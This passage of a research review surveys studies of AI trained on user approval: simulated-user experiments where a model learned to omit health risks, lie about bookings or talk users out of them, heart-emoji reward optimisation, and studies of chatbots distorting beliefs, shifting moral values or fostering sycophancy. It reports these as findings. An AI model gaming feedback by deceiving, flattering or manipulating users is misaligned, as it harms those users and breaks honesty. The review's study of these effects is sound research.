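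Most of these cases exploit weaknesses that the simulated users already had. In the case closest to the two-step example, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, had little effect on the therapy conversations. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. The researchers made the safety data by splitting comparisons into separate good and bad examples, so the experiment doesn't test training on pairs.

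*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with real users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. A heart is also a rating of a single response, although the helpfulness and safety reward models used alongside the heart model learned from comparisons. In a live test, giving the heart model a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The tone became more cheerful, and too much optimisation produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The researchers did not measure whether users' preferences changed, so we can't tell how much of the 28% increase came from better answers and how much from more effective appeals for a heart.

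Users may also approve of influence that they later regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. These are single ratings from users who chose to give them, and they don't establish that the influence caused the approval. Some users sent personal messages that the model had written for them and later said "it wasn't me". The problem may extend to preference models, since one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the response with more potential for distortion.

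### Whether conversation changes what people prefer

The best evidence on the second step concerns whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between an AI and a human for a talk about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute text conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. The choice was pairwise, but it was between two kinds of partner rather than two responses.

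Most of the gap came from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. Among participants in the final analysis who were assigned to a human, the share choosing AI fell from 62% beforehand to 45.5% afterwards. Among those assigned to the AI, it rose by only about two points, from 68%. The question was worded slightly differently the two times, so these changes are less certain than the gap itself.

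A 28-day study with OpenAI gives clearer evidence of movement towards AI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said separately whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues:

| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
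|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study had no group that didn't use the AI, but it assigned topics at random, so it does show that personal conversations made a difference. It also asked about AI and humans separately and found that AI became more acceptable while humans became less so, which a forced choice between the two could not have shown.

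The shift may have happened partly because people learned more about the AI. In the laboratory studies, people who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, including those who had wanted a human. Someone who corrects a mistaken expectation has a good reason to choose differently. People also reported only what they intended to do, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom they actually turned to.

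Chatbots can also change people's values when instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios one at a time, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, towards strictness or leniency, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The control conversations did not change their ratings. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots raised or lowered the amount of defence spending people preferred, but had no significant effect on their preferences for other areas of spending. Neither experiment shows that training a chatbot on approval would make it persuasive.

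Some effects may appear too late for ordinary feedback to capture. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases its main finding on a study in which people had 12 sessions with a chatbot over three weeks. In a separate study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for three turns each and chose which to continue with. People choosing after a few minutes can't take account of a drawback that appears only after weeks of use, and most of the comparisons that developers collect are also made after only brief use.
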